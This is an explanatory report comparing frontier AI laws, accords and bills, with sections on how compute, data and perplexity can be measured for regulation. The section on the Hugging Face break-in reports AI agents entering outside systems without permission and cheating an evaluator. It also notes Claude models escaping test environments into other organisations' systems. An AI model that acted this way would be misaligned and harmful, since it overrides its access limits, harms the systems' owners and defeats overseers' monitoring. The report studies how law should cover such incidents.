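### South Korea's AI Basic Act

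South Korea's law took effect on 22 January 2026. Its safety duties apply to AI systems whose training took at least 10^26 FLOP, a threshold the government set by decree. The developer must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, run a process for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. The ministry can investigate and order corrections.

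The maximum fine is 30 million won, or about $20,000, and a company that breaches the safety duties can be fined only if it then ignores a corrective order. The government also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. A fine of this size would not deter a company that could save $20 million by skipping a safety measure, though the ministry's orders may still matter to a company that wants to keep doing business in South Korea.

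### The White House Accord

The accord that six companies signed on 29 September 2026 runs to two pages, including a page of signatures. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of checks:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including risks from cyber, biological and chemical attacks. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
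2. An internal team tests whether the controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people running the controls and from both sets of auditors.

This is close to how large companies organise financial control and, unlike many older promises, it covers training as well as release. However, the findings go to the company's own board, and none of the four layers includes reporting to a regulator or the public. The signatories also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards and accepted that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

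The accord set no dates, but on 3 December the companies agreed on deadlines with the administration's AI task force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form the internal team, hire the external auditor and, as Stan reports, announce a roadmap and timeline for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The deadline for the board review is less firm, as each company "will aim to" have its committee meet by the same date, according to the White House statement that Reuters quotes in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

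An auditor hired in December will have no minimum standards to audit against until the end of January. The company will also write those standards itself, so it could choose modest ones and pass the audit.

The accord sets no date by which an auditor must finish. A company could hire a firm on 31 December, give it a narrow task and receive the first report in 2028 without missing any of the agreed dates. The accord also creates no regulatory requirements and has no penalties, so a company that did miss a date would mainly face embarrassment, and perhaps the displeasure of an administration that has other ways to put pressure on it.

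### The proposed FRONTIER Act

A much more detailed scheme, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is before Congress but has not become law, so it binds nobody. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the bill with four colleagues on 23 July. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) shows that it was referred to two House committees that day and had not received a vote as of September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported on 17 September that no AI bill had yet reached the House floor. OpenAI, one of the companies the bill would cover, supports it, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

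The bill combines a compute threshold for models with financial thresholds for the companies that develop them. A "frontier developer" has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A "large" frontier developer has also, over the previous 36 months, had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. A "very large" one has had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over the same period. Each group has the duties of the groups below it, plus its own.

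| Group | Added duties |
|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents to the Commerce Department within 72 hours |
| Large | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an independent auditor every year to check compliance with it; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
| Very large | Hire a government-licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months on whether the safety measures are good enough |

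Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would run the system and could raise the thresholds by regulation but not lower them. If better methods let developers train a dangerous model with fewer than 10^26 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover it.

#### The auditor and the verifier

Each year, an auditor checks whether the company followed its own framework. The bill bars the auditor and the company from having a financial interest in each other, and forbids payment that depends on the audit's result. The auditor gets access to staff, systems and unredacted records, but the company may require the auditor to read the records on site and take no notes away. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

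The verifier has the harder task of judging whether the framework itself is adequate. This fixes the weakness of an audit that only holds a company to its own promises. The standard is "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", which the bill defines as enough mitigation for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe means a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage.

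That standard could allow very dangerous models. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of contributing to a disaster that costs $500 billion. The expected loss is $5 billion, so on a simple calculation the model would pass if its expected benefits were $6 billion. The bill also doesn't specify who must benefit. A profitable model might pass even if its owner and customers got most of the benefits and the danger fell on everyone else, which is the starting point of the economic case for oversight.

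The verifier sends its report to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time, so the company can't edit or delay what the government sees. The public gets a redacted version, and officials can challenge redactions that go too far. The company still chooses and pays the verifier, which critics of the bill object to.

The bill partly offsets this. The Under Secretary can order an extra assessment at any time and must revoke a verifier's licence if the models it approved turn out to lack acceptable safeguards. The verifier keeps its licence if it had found the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the company failed to make. This gives verifiers a reason to write harsh reports, because overlooking a fault could lose them their licence.

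However, the bill protects licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes unless a victim can prove wilful misconduct. In the earlier example of a lenient auditor, the main reason to be honest was the risk of losing $20 million. The immunity removes whatever part of that loss would have come from lawsuits, so deterrence would depend on the risk to the firm's licence and reputation.

It is also unclear whether anyone could do the verifier's job yet. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) made this criticism of OpenAI's blueprint for federal rules, saying that its third-party audits and tests for severe risks "rely on methodologies and deliverables that do not yet exist". The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the licensing rules, but the Under Secretary can grant a licence only after finding that every element of the applicant's plan is adequate to ensure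 acceptable safety. An official who applied that test honestly might license nobody for some time. This would delay the duty to hire a verifier, which begins only a year after the first suitable licence.

#### The power to stop a model

The bill would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". A verifier who finds such a risk must refer it to the Secretary within 72 hours. The Secretary can then issue a provisional order lasting at most 45 days, without advance notice if the danger is too urgent to allow it. A final order requires a written finding of fact and lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with a new finding. The company can demand a hearing, at which the government must justify the order, and can challenge a final order in court.

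Breaking an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and someone who did so wilfully could go to prison for ten years. The measure is the only American one discussed here that expressly lets a named official halt work inside a laboratory. It would also prevent any official, including the President, from restricting a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk by any other means.

#### What would happen to the state laws

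In exchange for federal rules, states could no longer impose "new substantive obligations" on developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside audits or incident reports. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the statutes this clause targets. The word "new" leaves some room for argument about existing duties, but the clause also forbids states to enforce such obligations.

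If the clause does displace SB 315, it could delay the first compulsory audit. The Illinois audits start in 2028, while a federal law passed in 2027 would give large developers a year from enactment to hire an auditor. But the verifiers would examine the largest companies more deeply than Illinois requires. States would keep their general laws on matters such as consumer protection, as well as their rules for users of AI and for protecting children.

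### How the rules compare

| Rule | Whom it covers | Main duties | Outside check and penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 FLOP | Test the model, reduce risks, secure it, report serious incidents | AI Office can evaluate the model; up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
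| California SB 53 | Developers above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a framework; report incidents in 15 days | No audit; up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework; report incidents in 72 hours | No yearly audit; up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
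| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Duties similar to those in California and New York | Independent audit every year | January 2027; audits from 2028 |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Developers of systems at or above 10^26 FLOP | Manage risks, monitor incidents, submit results | Ministry can investigate and order corrections; up to 30 million won | January 2026 |
| White House Accord | Six signatories | Internal controls, internal team, board committee | Auditor that the company hires; no penalty | First dates on 31 December 2026 |
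| FRONTIER Act (a bill) | Developers above 10^26 operations, in three groups | Framework, reports on models and incidents | Yearly auditor, plus a licensed verifier for the largest; up to $1 million a day | Most duties within a year of enactment |

The company with $10 billion in turnover from the earlier example risks a fine of up to $300 million in the EU and up to $1 million for a single violation in California. The federal FRONTIER Act also sets the fine at $1 million but counts each day as a separate violation. With the same $20 million saving and 50% chance of being caught as before, the federal fine becomes a deterrent once the breach has lasted more than 40 days.

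All the binding thresholds depend at least partly on training compute, and whether that selects the right companies has to be measured. No law now in force requires a yearly outside audit. The accord will bring in auditors first, but they will have the least power behind them.

### Would the break-in at Hugging Face have to be reported?

In an incident that ran from May to July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. Goyal and colleagues (November 2026) say that this did not trigger SB 53's requirement to report critical safety incidents. A member of the public might expect such a requirement to cover it.

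The reason lies in a few words of the definition. SB 53 recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury;
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about;
- loss of control of a model "causing death or bodily injury";
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk, except in a test designed to provoke that behaviour.

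What happened would naturally be described as loss of control, but the words about death and injury exclude it because there are no reports that anyone was hurt. They would also exclude a theft of the weights that led to no deaths or injuries. The second item doesn't apply either, because the law defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth item comes closest to applying, since it requires no injury and the agents did cheat an evaluator. But getting through a network restriction isn't necessarily deception. OpenAI might also argue that the behaviour arose in a test, though a test of hacking skill is not obviously "designed to elicit" deception of the developer. Even if the agents did deceive OpenAI, the episode would also have to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, and OpenAI would be the first to judge whether it did.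 A stricter reader could reach the opposite conclusion to Goyal and colleagues on this item. The definition is weak because it leaves so much to the judgement of the company that has to report.

New York nearly adopted a wider rule. The version of the RAISE Act that its legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model acting without a user's request if this gave evidence of an increased risk of critical harm, even if that harm had not occurred. Later amendments replaced much of that text with language modelled on California's.

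The FRONTIER Act would close most of the gap by dropping the injury condition for both loss of control and stolen weights. Its third kind of incident is just "Loss of control of such model". Incident reports would have to state whether the incident involved internal use. However, the bill doesn't define loss of control, so a company could claim that it never lost control of agents inside another company's network because it could still switch them off. Defining loss of control to include unauthorised access to outside systems would prevent that claim.

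The EU AI Act defines a serious incident by its results, such as death, serious harm to property or disruption of critical infrastructure. Under the more specific Code of Practice, signatories should report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days. OpenAI signed the Code, so a break-in of this kind appears reportable under it if the breach counts as serious and the rules cover the model involved. The Act applies to models on the EU market, so it is less clear whether it covers an unreleased one.

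The White House Accord has a clause on models that hack into systems, but it does not address the reporting of such incidents. The clause follows disclosures by three of the signatories. Mascellino notes that Anthropic reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from test environments and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and that Meta has also disclosed a testing incident. Under the accord, news of another such case would go to the board's committee.

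Even with a better definition, the OpenAI report would not have come much sooner. The FRONTIER Act's 72-hour deadline runs from when the developer knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. OpenAI could argue that it reached that point only with its July audit, some two months after the first signs.

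## Measuring which companies hold the compute and the data

A regulator that enforces a compute threshold has to know which companies have crossed it, and most of the evidence is private. Public estimates are good enough to identify the few companies that own most of the world's AI chips. They are less reliable for individual models, and nobody has a good way to measure how much data each company holds.

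### Who owns the chips and who uses them

At the end of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% at the start of 2024, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry's chips, models and spending. Google held the most. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25% of all compute sold since 2022, and around three quarters of that is on chips Google designs itself.

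These shares are based on H100-equivalents, a unit that expresses each chip's peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic as a multiple of an Nvidia H100's. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure, so a million TPUv7s count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* put the world total at more than 15 million in January 2026.

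Ownership doesn't show who trains models, since OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips, while Google and Meta use part of their own fleets for search, advertising or outside customers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore estimates use separately from ownership:

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
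| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The five medians add up to 6.1 million, or roughly 40% of the world total, though the sum and the world total come from different datasets. Only some of this capacity is used to train models. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between research and serving users. In 2024, most of its research compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

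Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* estimates who owns AI chips by converting the revenue that chip makers report into numbers of chips, then assigning the chips to buyers using company disclosures, analysts' estimates and press reports. It runs a simulation many times with different plausible values and gives the median, with an interval from the 5th to the 95th percentile.

This method leaves out chips smuggled past export controls and assigns a significant minority of the world's compute to an "Other" category. It counts chips when the maker delivers them, which can be months before anyone switches them on, and it doesn't show which country they are in. The estimate for OpenAI has a firmer basis than most because OpenAI has disclosed its total electrical capacity (1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025). For Google DeepMind, Epoch has to guess how Google divides its chips, so the top of the interval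 for its estimate is two and a half times the bottom.

A second dataset, Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026), counts Nvidia chips by owner or operator and separates working chips from those that companies have only announced. Because it counts only Nvidia chips, it would badly understate Google's computing resources.

All these figures also go out of date quickly. Emberson reports in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that total capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If that pace held through 2026, about two thirds of the computing power in place by December was added after the period the 71% figure covers.

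The concentration makes oversight through reporting easier, because a government that required reports from five cloud and technology companies would cover most of the world's AI compute. It would still have to combine the reports, because the large developers spread their work across several suppliers. OpenAI uses Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic uses Amazon, Google and, more recently, SpaceX.

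### What is known about data

Only one company can use a chip at a time, but any number can copy the same web page, so ranking companies by how much text they hold would mean little. The data that matters for market power is data that one company has and its rivals can't get.

Villalobos and colleagues (2024), in *Will We Run Out of Data?*, estimated the stock of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one) and expected developers to use all of it between 2026 and 2032. Website owners are also restricting access to some of this text. *Consent in Crisis* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) found that, within a year, site owners had put more than 5% of the tokens in C4, a widely used collection of web text, off limits to AI crawlers through the files that give crawlers instructions. Among the best-maintained sources, the share was more than 28%. These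 restrictions favour companies that gathered the text earlier and those that can pay for it now.

The prices of a few data licences are known. Reddit told investors in 2024 that it had signed data agreements worth a total of $203 million over two to three years, and Reuters reported that Google was paying about $60 million a year. OpenAI signed an agreement with Reddit that May, so Google's licence wasn't strictly exclusive. But Reddit blocked crawlers from companies without an agreement, and 404 Media found in July 2024 that Google had become the only major search engine able to show recent Reddit posts.

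A $60 million licence is a small expense for a leading developer but out of reach for a start-up with $50 million in the bank. Epoch AI's Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. The licence would be 0.6% of that.

No one can buy the data that a company's own products generate. Google has search queries and YouTube, Meta has posts from its social networks, and OpenAI has the conversations of around a billion users. Conversations are useful in post-training because they show which answers people accept and which they correct. Outsiders can't easily tell how much this data improves a model, because the companies don't publish comparisons of models trained with and without it.

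#### What two competition authorities found

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began reviewing foundation models, the general-purpose models on which others build products, in 2023. In its initial report that September, the CMA thought new developers could still compete using public data, but warned that this might change if proprietary data became necessary. By its April 2024 update, it was more worried. It had counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking Google, Apple, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and Nvidia to other companies in the field. It warned that companies controlling compute, data or expertise might restrict access to them, that companies with strong positions in consumer markets might steer customers to their own models, and that partnerships could reinforce both problems.

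The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) studied fewer deals, but in more detail because it had ordered the companies to answer its questions. Its staff report of January 2025, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, covers Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's investments in Anthropic. The cloud companies received equity or a share of revenue, along with some rights to consultation, control or exclusivity. The developers had to spend a large part of the investment on their investor's cloud services. The investors also gained access to technical and business information that other companies couldn't see.

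The staff concluded that such deals could limit other developers' access to chips and engineers, make it costly for the AI partner to change supplier, and give the cloud company information its competitors lack. The study didn't try to show that these effects had happened. OpenAI and Anthropic have since added suppliers, so some of the exclusivity has loosened.

The finding about information may matter most for oversight. A cloud company with an investor's access to a developer's plans can answer more of a regulator's questions than one that only rents out computers, but it would be reporting on a business it partly owns.

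Since August 2025, the EU has required developers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training data. The Commission's template covers public datasets, licensed material, web pages, user data and synthetic data, and large developers must list the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content. The summaries can show which kinds of sources each developer used, but not prices or exclusive terms, so a regulator also needs the contracts.

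### How to estimate training compute

There are two standard ways to estimate the operations in a training run. The method based on model size is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. For each token, every parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition as the model makes its prediction, which is two operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 200 billion parameters and 20 trillion training tokens therefore needs

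6 × (2 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is above the European threshold of 10^25 and below the American ones of 10^26.

The formula uses only *active* parameters. Many large models contain groups of parameters, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek's technical report on its V3 model (2024) gives 671 billion parameters in total, of which 37 billion are active, and 14.8 trillion training tokens. Using the active parameters gives 3.3 × 10^24, well below the European threshold. An official who mistakenly used the total would get 6 × 10^25, far above it.

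The second method starts from the hardware:

training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × utilisation × time

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It is below 100% because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for each other. If a company runs 20,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, at 40% utilisation for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds), the total is about 6 × 10^25 FLOP.

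The usual mistakes here concern speed and utilisation. An H100 reaches about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic and twice that in 8-bit, so an official who assumes the wrong format can be off by a factor of two. The total also depends on how operations are counted. Our World in Data's *Notable AI models*, which presents Epoch's database, counts a combined multiply-and-add as two operations, so a company that counted it as one would report half as many.

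The size method needs the number of active parameters and tokens, which only the developer knows. The hardware method needs the type and number of chips and the hours they ran, which a cloud supplier has in its billing records. The supplier usually doesn't know the utilisation or which of the customer's projects used the chips. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, developers may use either method, and the estimate should be within 30% of the true figure.

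#### Checking what a company reports

Since the two methods use different evidence, an inspector can compare them. DeepSeek also reported that V3's main training took 2.664 million chip-hours. Given the chips' 16-bit peak speed, that is consistent with 3.3 × 10^24 operations if utilisation was about 35%, which is plausible.

Suppose a company declares the model from the first example, which took 2.4 × 10^25 operations to train, but its cloud supplier's records show the 20,000 chips running for 90 days. At 40% utilisation, those chips would have finished training the model in about 35 days. The inspector should ask what the chips did for the other 55 days. The explanation may be innocent, such as failed runs or experiments, or the company may have trained an undeclared model.

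Electricity use is a further check. If each chip draws 700 watts, 20,000 of them draw 14 megawatts, and Epoch AI says a whole data centre typically draws about twice as much as its chips. A meter should show about 28 megawatts, which adds up to about 60 gigawatt-hours over the 90 days. The meter would reveal a hidden cluster of that size, but not whether the chips were training a model or serving customers.

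For stronger proof, *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that chips regularly record a fingerprint of the weights they hold. The developer would keep a log of the training run, and an inspector could repeat a few random stretches to check that they produce the recorded weights. Inventing such a log afterwards would be hard. The scheme requires changes to the chips' built-in software and a place where inspectors can run the code securely, so a regulator couldn't introduce it quickly.

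Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes a simpler measure. It includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and the company plans to let embedded evaluators check such figures. That would help with the 55 unexplained days if the evaluators can see the underlying records.

### Which models cross the thresholds

OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023, was probably the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. By June 2025, Epoch AI had counted more than 30. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 such models by the end of 2028, including 45 to 148 above 10^26 FLOP.

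An exact count for late 2026 isn't possible. Our World in Data reported in December that about half of the 1,102 notable models in Epoch's database have no compute figure, including many of the newest leading models. Of the models with a figure, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has the highest estimate, at about 9.4 × 10^26 floating-point operations, and the top seven all come from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google.

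Anthropic is absent from that list for a reason that matters for the law. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports, based on disclosures by two of the company's co-founders, that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP to train, including some that advanced the frontier. Outside estimates of their training compute had been much too high.

California's duty to publish a report with each new release applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so some of the most capable models in the world may fall outside it. The law's total includes later fine-tuning, so whether the duty covers each Anthropic model depends on whether the company's compute figure includes fine-tuning too. Anthropic would still be a frontier developer under the law if any of its models had exceeded the threshold, but otherwise the law would not apply to one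 of the leading companies at all.

#### Why the numbers lose their meaning

Developers keep finding ways to reach the same performance with less compute. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months since 2012, with a range of five to 14 months. At that rate, performance that needs 10^26 operations today would need 10^25 in a little over two years (3.3 halvings), and a threshold fixed at 10^26 would miss it.

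A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a large one, which is called distillation. In January 2025, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples from its R1 reasoning model to train smaller models, including one based on Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with 32 billion parameters. The Qwen model's original training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations by the size formula, and the additional training took far less. The distilled model matched or beat OpenAI's o1-mini on several tests of mathematics and coding. A rule could add the large model's compute to the small one's total, but a company that distils a rival's model through its public interface doesn't know how much compute the rival used.

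**Reinforcement learning** is the reward-based part of post-training. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had similar pre-training but scored 127 and 149 on an index that merges many capability tests, and that much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. Laws that count all training compute include this stage in principle, but if it is small compared with pre-training, it can change what a model can do while hardly changing the total.

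Training thresholds don't count the compute a model uses when it runs, although a model can often solve harder problems by first writing out a longer chain of reasoning. Generating a token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^17 operations to write a million tokens. That is a lot of reasoning for a single problem, but it takes only about one sixty-millionth of the compute used to train the model. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the capacity to run AI agents is also growing faster than raw compute, which grew 2.6 times.

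It is hard to say how much each of the last two contributed. Epoch AI found that AI capabilities began improving faster in the same few months that developers adopted more reinforcement learning, longer reasoning and more compute for running models. One of its four measures, which allowed models only five attempts at each task and no outside tools, showed no acceleration.

### Are compute thresholds still worth having?

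In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the best-known defence of such thresholds, Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler argue that compute is the best available initial filter for finding models that deserve a closer look. More compute generally means more capability, and so more potential for harm. A company can estimate the amount before training starts, when there is no model to test. The estimate costs little, and outsiders can check it. A company that uses less compute to stay under the threshold will usually get a weaker model. But Heim and Koessler think evaluations of the finished model, rather than compute, should determine which safety measures a company takes.

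In *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, Sara Hooker (2024) argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes too fast for a threshold fixed in law. At the time, she led the research lab of Cohere, a developer of language models. For example, she notes that Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperformed the older Falcon model with 180 billion. By the size formula, Llama 3 also used about a fifth as much compute. Hooker also asks what counts towards the total when a model goes through many stages of training. She would prefer thresholds that change with the field, combined with other measures of risk.

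The two papers agree that a model's danger can't be judged from compute alone. They differ on how much harm results when a compute threshold misclassifies a model, which depends on what the rule requires above the threshold. If companies only have to fill in a form, including a harmless model does very little harm. Missing a dangerous model does great harm under any rule, unless the regulator has another way to reach it.

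Heim and Koessler's argument was strong in 2024, when the largest training runs mostly produced the most capable models. The Claude disclosure weakens it for the 10^26 threshold, because developers now seem able to train a frontier model below that threshold without trying to evade it. The argument still works for the European threshold, which is ten times lower, and the Commission can also consider models below it. The drawback of the lower threshold is that Kumar and Manning expect a large number of models to cross it, many of which will be ordinary by then.

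A threshold that rises with the largest training run to date would keep the number of covered models manageable. Kumar and Manning forecast that about 14 to 16 models a year would come within a factor of ten of that run. However, such a rule would release a model from oversight because a competitor had trained a bigger one, even though the first model was no safer. Companies would also find it harder to know in advance whether the rule applied to them.

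### Triggers based on the company

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argue in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025) that the law should target companies rather than models. They prefer a threshold based on a company's total spending on AI research and development, and give $1 billion a year as an example. Many of the risks come from what a company does across all its projects, such as how it guards its weights or uses unreleased models. A rule tied to one model doesn't cover this conduct, and it gives the company a reason to arrange its training runs so that no single model reaches the threshold. Financial regulators already supervise large banks and insurers as whole institutions.

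Spending is also easier to verify than it sounds, since companies already keep audited accounts and cloud suppliers have billing records. Deciding which spending to count is harder. A carmaker may spend billions on self-driving software that poses none of the risks these laws address, and free computing credits from an investor may not appear in the accounts as spending.

A company can also become important before it spends very much. Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, when it was already a leading developer. In the third quarter of 2026 alone, it spent nearly $10 billion, which is the FRONTIER Act's three-year spending threshold for its largest companies. A spending threshold would have started to apply to Anthropic late, though it clearly applies now.

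*Revenue* is simpler to check, and the laws in California and New York include it. But a revenue test misses laboratories that rely on investors' money. Safe Superintelligence, founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without releasing a product. The test would also miss a developer that gives its models away.

The number of *users* is the obvious measure of influence over the public. The EU applies its strictest rules for online platforms to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, and its AI Act lists the number of a model's business users among the grounds for designating it. But the number of users doesn't account for models that a company keeps for its own research, and nobody can count the users of a model whose weights are on the internet. A threshold based on users would also include popular apps that run on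 someone else's model.

| Trigger | Evidence a regulator needs | Who slips through |
|---|---|---|
| One model's training compute | Parameters and tokens, or chip records | Efficient developers, distilled models, systems that use much of their compute after training |
| Research spending | Accounts, cloud bills and a definition of AI research | Young companies, and those that copy or adapt others' models cheaply |
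| Revenue | Accounts, including those of affiliates | Laboratories without products, developers that give models away |
| Users | Usage records | Developers that use their best models only in-house, and those that publish weights |

How a law combines its triggers matters as much as which ones it uses. California's heavier duties apply only to companies with both high compute and high revenue, so a company below either threshold avoids them. A law that required only one of the two would have far fewer gaps, but it would also cover more companies that pose little danger. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a company below their threshold might build a dangerous model, and a compute trigger could be added to cover that case.

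### The dispute over perplexity

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed measuring models by how well they predict text. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), which reports scores that laboratories normally keep secret and suggests using the measure in shared safety standards. On 30 November Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, backed the idea in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people.

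A base model gives a probability to every possible next token. The *pre-training loss*, or log-perplexity, is the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e raised to that average. A log-perplexity of 0.90 means a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.5 equally likely tokens. A log-perplexity of 0.70 means a perplexity of about 2.

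Pachocki expects "further transformative capabilities" when models' scores fall to about 0.68 to 0.70 on OpenAI's scale. He proposes that developers agree not to pass a first limit, "based on perplexity and other measurements", until they have met a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. From his data, Cotra and Denain (2026) calculate in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the log-perplexity of OpenAI's models fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026. A fall from 0.90 to 0.70 would take nine years at the old rate and 15 months at the new one. The models are scored on a small sample of OpenAI's own code, and the philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the sudden shift to a faster decline is a product of the measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thinks this is possible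 but unlikely.

A perplexity threshold has one clear advantage over a compute threshold because it accounts for better training methods, such as those that made the 2026 Claude models possible. These methods lower perplexity without using more compute.

#### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but argued that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. His main evidence, as Faisal reports it, is a comparison of several OpenAI models' loss with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the same index on which GPT-4o scored 127.

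| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.90 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.90 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.90 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.88 | 137 |

The first three models have almost the same loss but very different abilities. A loss limit of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Three Claude models with nearly equal losses scored 130, 133 and 140. Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on what a model can do but no upper bound. He also fears that a limit would push laboratories towards smaller base models with heavier reinforcement learning, which might be less safe.

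This is a strong objection to a limit on loss alone, but a weaker one to what Pachocki wrote, because he mentioned other measurements and himself listed progress outside pre-training among the problems. Kaplan doesn't reject common limits either. He would use a capability score taken after all training, tests of whether a model can evade the systems that monitor it, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

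#### Comparing companies, and cheating

Scores from different companies aren't comparable, because each company measures its models on its own text and divides text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, notes that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. Suppose two models each have a total loss of 900 on the same passage. If one splits the passage into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,300, their average losses per token are 0.90 and 0.69. The second score falls inside Pachocki's danger zone even though both models predict the passage equally well. Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens corrects for this difference, but the companies would also have to test their models on a common set of texts that none of them has trained on.

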